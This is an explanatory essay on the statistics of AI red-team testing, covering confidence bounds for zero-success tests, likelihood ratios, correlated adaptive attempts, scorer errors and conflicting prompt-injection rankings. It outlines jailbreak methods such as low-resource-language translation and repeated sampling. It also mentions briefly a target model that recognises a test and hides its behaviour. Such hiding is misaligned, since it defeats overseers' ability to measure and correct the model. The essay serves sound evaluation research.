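Knowing only that an attack can succeed is little help to a buyer. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants broke all 13 models at least once in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. A company that asked only whether an attacker could hijack each model would therefore have had no reason to prefer any of them.

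### What a clean result rules out

A success rate of zero in an exercise doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of working, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 attempts all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. At any rate above 0.99%, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%. For n attempts that all fail, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

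| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

Even if none of the Y-12 guards had seen the plans, their four wins in a row would have been compatible with attackers winning half the time. Sites that hold a full assault every few years can never get a tight bound on the attackers' success rate this way. AI testers can get a tighter one because each prompt costs almost nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight sets of test questions. The largest had 2,100 questions, and the well-known AdvBench had 520.

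The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, fails when no attack succeeds. It draws new samples from the results already collected, so if every attack failed, every new sample contains only failures and the estimated interval has zero width. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports such an interval, from 0% to 0%, and notes that the exact upper bound is 3.6%. That matches the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval for 100 trials with no successes.

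The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on harm from a different set unless something links the two. She compared two lists of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the listed prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. Ordinary users are not attackers, however, so the lists might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do.

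### Whether one success outweighs many failures

Many people believe that one successful attack proves more than any number of failed ones. They are right about possibility, since one confirmed success refutes the claim that an attack cannot work and no run of failures can prove it. For claims about rates, the answer depends on how common success is. The likelihood ratio gives a way to check:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the system is dangerous ÷ chance of the result if it is acceptable

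Multiplying the odds that the system is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and two possible systems. The dangerous one gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one to 0.05%. The ratios are:

clean result: (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

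one harmful answer: 2 × (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵¹⁹ = 1.54

The 2 appears because the dangerous system is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the system is dangerous would lower it to 44% after a clean result, or raise it to 61% after one harmful answer. The harmful answer is stronger evidence, but neither result should change anyone's belief by much.

At higher rates the order reverses. The table keeps 520 prompts and a dangerous system with twice the harm rate of the acceptable one.

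| Harm rates compared | Ratio after a clean result | Ratio after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |

In the third row, a clean result divides the odds of danger by about 1.7, while a harmful answer multiplies them by only 1.2. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the dangerous system's rate is about 0.13%, and that this threshold falls as the number of prompts grows.

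Kaur correctly writes that a clean result in the bottom row outweighs a single observed failure, but readers could easily miss that both results point towards safety. The dangerous system would give about five harmful answers on average and the acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful answer is fewer than either would usually produce.

All these figures depend on the assumption that even the acceptable system occasionally does harm. If the comparison is instead with a system that never does harm, one genuine harmful answer rules that system out. Kaur allows for false alarms because testers make mistakes. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a success 1% of the time, a reproduced success can multiply by about 100 the odds that the system is capable of the harm. She warns against comparing that 100 with the 0.77, because the 100 concerns whether harm is possible and the 0.77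 concerns how often it happens. That comparison probably explains much of the appeal of the common belief about successes and failures.

The calculation also shows how large a test has to be. For a clean result to divide the odds of danger by ten, the test needs about 460 prompts when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, about 4,600 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%, and about 46,000 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%. How far the odds need to move depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing a dangerous system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to divide the odds by 100. That takes 915 prompts at the highest rates and 92,097 at the lowest. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for longer lists of prompts.

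### A red team that breaks everything

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per attempt than a list of prompts, but only if they do better against dangerous systems than against acceptable ones. The ratio used for a single prompt also applies to a whole attack campaign.

| Campaigns that break a dangerous system | Campaigns that break an acceptable system | Ratio after a success | Ratio after a failure |
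|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, one failed campaign is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts, if the two kinds of system have harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. In the third row, Red has a high attack success rate, but its result is no evidence about which kind of system it faced. The same is true of a red team that fails against both kinds. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the argument and did not measure them.

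A system can be acceptable even if Red breaks it nine times in ten, because Red may be more capable than any likely attacker. For example, a bank vault might stop any burglar likely to try it but not a national laboratory's engineers. If those engineers can open every vault on the market, their success shows that this one can be opened but doesn't help a buyer choose. Testing it with ordinary burglars' tools would be more useful.

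To learn how often Red breaks a dangerous system, testers need a positive control, a target they already know to be vulnerable. At a guarded site, managers could leave one gate unlocked and see whether Red finds it. If Red misses the gate, its failure to find other weaknesses is weak evidence that the site is secure. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build control models but almost never publish Red's success rate against them. It is harder to measure how often Red breaks an acceptable system, because testers would need a system they already know to be acceptable. Even a red team that easily breaks the control may learn nothing from a target model that recognises the test and hides its behaviour.

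### When 300 attempts are not 300 trials

The 1% upper bound for 300 failures assumes that the attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker's attempts are not, because the attacker uses each reply to plan the next prompt. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If ten experts each send 30 prompts and all fail, that counts as ten failed trials, and the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 26%. If a single expert fails after 300 prompts, the bound is 95%.

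To repeat an adaptive attack independently, organisers have to start again with a different attacker and no shared notes. If the second attacker has read the first one's report, the two campaigns are only partly independent.

Fixed lists have a milder form of the problem, because their writers often produce many versions of the same idea. If each idea has m versions and ρ is the correlation between their results, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as:

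effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 12 ideas in 25 versions each and a correlation of only 0.1 between versions of the same idea, 300 prompts give about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation for a formal bound.

Testers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur describes a 2023 Anthropic model card in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that led to at least one harmful response (1.2%) but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience. In the larger of its two contests, Gray Swan counted 4,951 successes in 76,228 chats with Llama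 3.3 70B, or 6.5%. That is a rate per chat, and a determined participant's chance of eventually succeeding could be far higher.

Some researchers try to calculate the effect of more attempts instead of making them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow each harmful request to have its own chance of success, and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, it follows that:

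share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests are very hard to break. If half the requests are still unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. If every request had the same chance of being broken on each try, only 0.1% would be. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

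The method is less dependable when some requests never work, which a beta distribution does not allow. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, many requests failed on all 100 tries. The researchers added a group of requests that never work to the statistical model, but it still did not reproduce their measured result at 100 tries, so they drew no conclusions about larger numbers. Anyone who extrapolates should first check that their model reproduces the results they have already measured.

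### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the rates must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported success rates against a Llama 2 model of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for a rival called GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, so repetition may account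 for most of the success of a sophisticated attack that needs 50 attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect and recommend giving plain requests the same number of attempts as the attack. They also show that scoring can be badly wrong. One of their attacks, which translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked best of eight with a 96.0% success rate when the scorer looked only for words of refusal. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

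If a test's "harmful" requests are harmless, its results mislead even when every response is scored perfectly. One list that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of its ten prompts about political activities asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe on this test mainly for answering requests that did not clearly break the policy.

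### Two systems that change places

Suppose each attempt to get System A to comply with a harmful request has a 5% chance of working, whatever the request. System B has a weakness that affects a fifth of harmful requests. Each attempt at those works half the time, and attempts at the others never work.

| What the testers report | System A | System B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try | 5% | 10% | A |
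| Success within 15 tries | 54% | 20% | B |
| Success on the first try, with a scorer that wrongly passes 10% of A's failures and 1% of B's | 14.5% | 10.9% | B |

The first two rows are correct. System A is safer against someone who loses their account after one bad request, and System B is safer against someone who can keep trying. A buyer has to decide which attacker matters. The third row is wrong about A because more than half of the apparent successes against A are scoring errors.

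The choice of scorer has reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based scorer gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a scorer built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. But in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of three models, the same model had the highest overall attack success rate under every scorer.

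The choice of attack can have the same effect even when the scorer and the number of tries are fixed. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed each attack up to 100 tries per request. Random changes to the wording broke one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 92% of requests and GPT-4o on 55%. An attack in which a second model rewrote the prompts broke the gpt-oss model on 41% and GPT-4o on 79%.

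In the summer of 2026, readers could find two opposite rankings of how well the three GPT-5.6 models resist prompt injection. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's published results, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own.

| Model | Anthropic's figures, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's figures, average success rate |
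|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol is the safest of the three in one column and the least safe in the other. The number of attempts could explain some of this difference, as it does for Systems A and B, but the companies also used different test environments and may have tested different versions. The published percentages are not enough to separate these causes. The only close match is for Sol, which failed on 3.1% of single attempts in Anthropic's figures.

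### What a report has to disclose

Each detail missing from a report leaves the reader to guess at part of the design bias.

| What to disclose | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| The claim and the attacker it concerns, both fixed before play | Whether the organisers picked the question to suit the answer |
| Red's information, access, tools and money | Whether a real attacker could do the same |
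| The attempts and time allowed, and when each success came | What a more or less patient attacker would achieve |
| What control scripted, forbade or overruled | Which findings came from the players |
| What Blue knew and could do | Whether the result holds on an ordinary day |
| The number of trials and successes, and what counts as a trial | How far chance could have moved the result |
| The scoring rule, and its error rate for each system | Whether a difference between systems is real |
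| Red's record against a target with a known weakness | Whether Red's failure means anything |

Kaur proposes a 22-entry form for AI tests, and developers could fill in most of the entries from records they already have. In nine public documents from AI developers, she found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that testers should choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report the result for each, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

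A nuclear plant would be unwise to publish every detail of its exercises, since a list of what the red team knew and where it got in would help a real attacker. The operator can still give these details to an outside inspector, and publish the number of exercises and how the winner of each is decided.

### Measuring the bias directly

Disclosure lets a reader guess the direction of a bias. Organisers can measure its size by running the exercise twice, changing one condition and keeping everything else the same:

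estimated effect of a condition = success rate with it − success rate without it

If the second version matches the real attack, the difference is the design bias. In the invented company network, Red succeeds 59% of the time when it is given a password and 38% when it is not. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of this 21-point gap would be about 7 points. With 20 runs of each, it would be more than 15 points, and the bias could easily go undetected.

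Matching the runs reduces the standard error. If organisers can replay the same attack with and without the password, so that the password never turns a success into a failure, the standard error for 100 pairs falls to about 4 points. This is easy with software, which can restart from an identical copy. Human teams remember the first run, so organisers should either have half the teams start with each version or use different teams for each version and accept the extra noise.

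Changing one condition at a time, as when comparing defended with undefended ranges or repeating a wargame with one assumption changed, can miss how conditions combine. In the company network, a free password alone adds 21 percentage points to Red's success rate, and removing the defender alone adds 27. A Red with both advantages always succeeds, so the true bias is 62 points, rather than the 48 obtained by adding the separate effects. Testing all four combinations of password and defender would reveal the difference.

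If organisers record the attempt on which each attack first succeeds, one test with 100 attempts also gives the success rate at every smaller number, without separate runs. In *Fair ASR*, an attack called TAP had a higher success rate than random rewording after five attempts against a small Llama model (60.5% to 43.5%), but a lower one after 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). A report with only one of those results would have misled some readers about which attack worked better.

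Using a test that allowed 100 attempts to estimate how often Red would succeed within five assumes that Red would play the first five the same way under either limit. A person with 100 attempts may spend the first ten exploring, and so do worse in the first five than someone who knew that five was the limit. Testers who care about short attacks should therefore run some tests with a short limit. They also need to count more than one resource, because an attack may make few attempts on the target but use a lot of computation to prepare each one.

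### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that evaluate AI. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), agrees with much of the research. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance, score every model by the same criteria, check automatic scoring against human judgement, and record each change to the procedure and its effect. It also lets evaluators vary the prompts between models to find each model's best performance, which is sensible for measuring ability but makes a record of the prompts essential.

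However, the guidance excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover Red's success rate against a vulnerable control, a series of attempt limits, or a rule for counting adaptive campaigns. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced US draft guidance in January 2026. That draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but it also covers only automated benchmarks. NIST said it expected to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

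Some developers already publish more than this guidance requires. Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 to 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat, while OpenAI and Google published no such series for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. VentureBeat found a similar pattern in mid-2026. Anthropic reported attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test of Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no test of hidden instructions for its Gemini 3 models. A company comparing the three developers' own documents could learn how repeated attempts affect an attacker's chances only for Anthropic's models.
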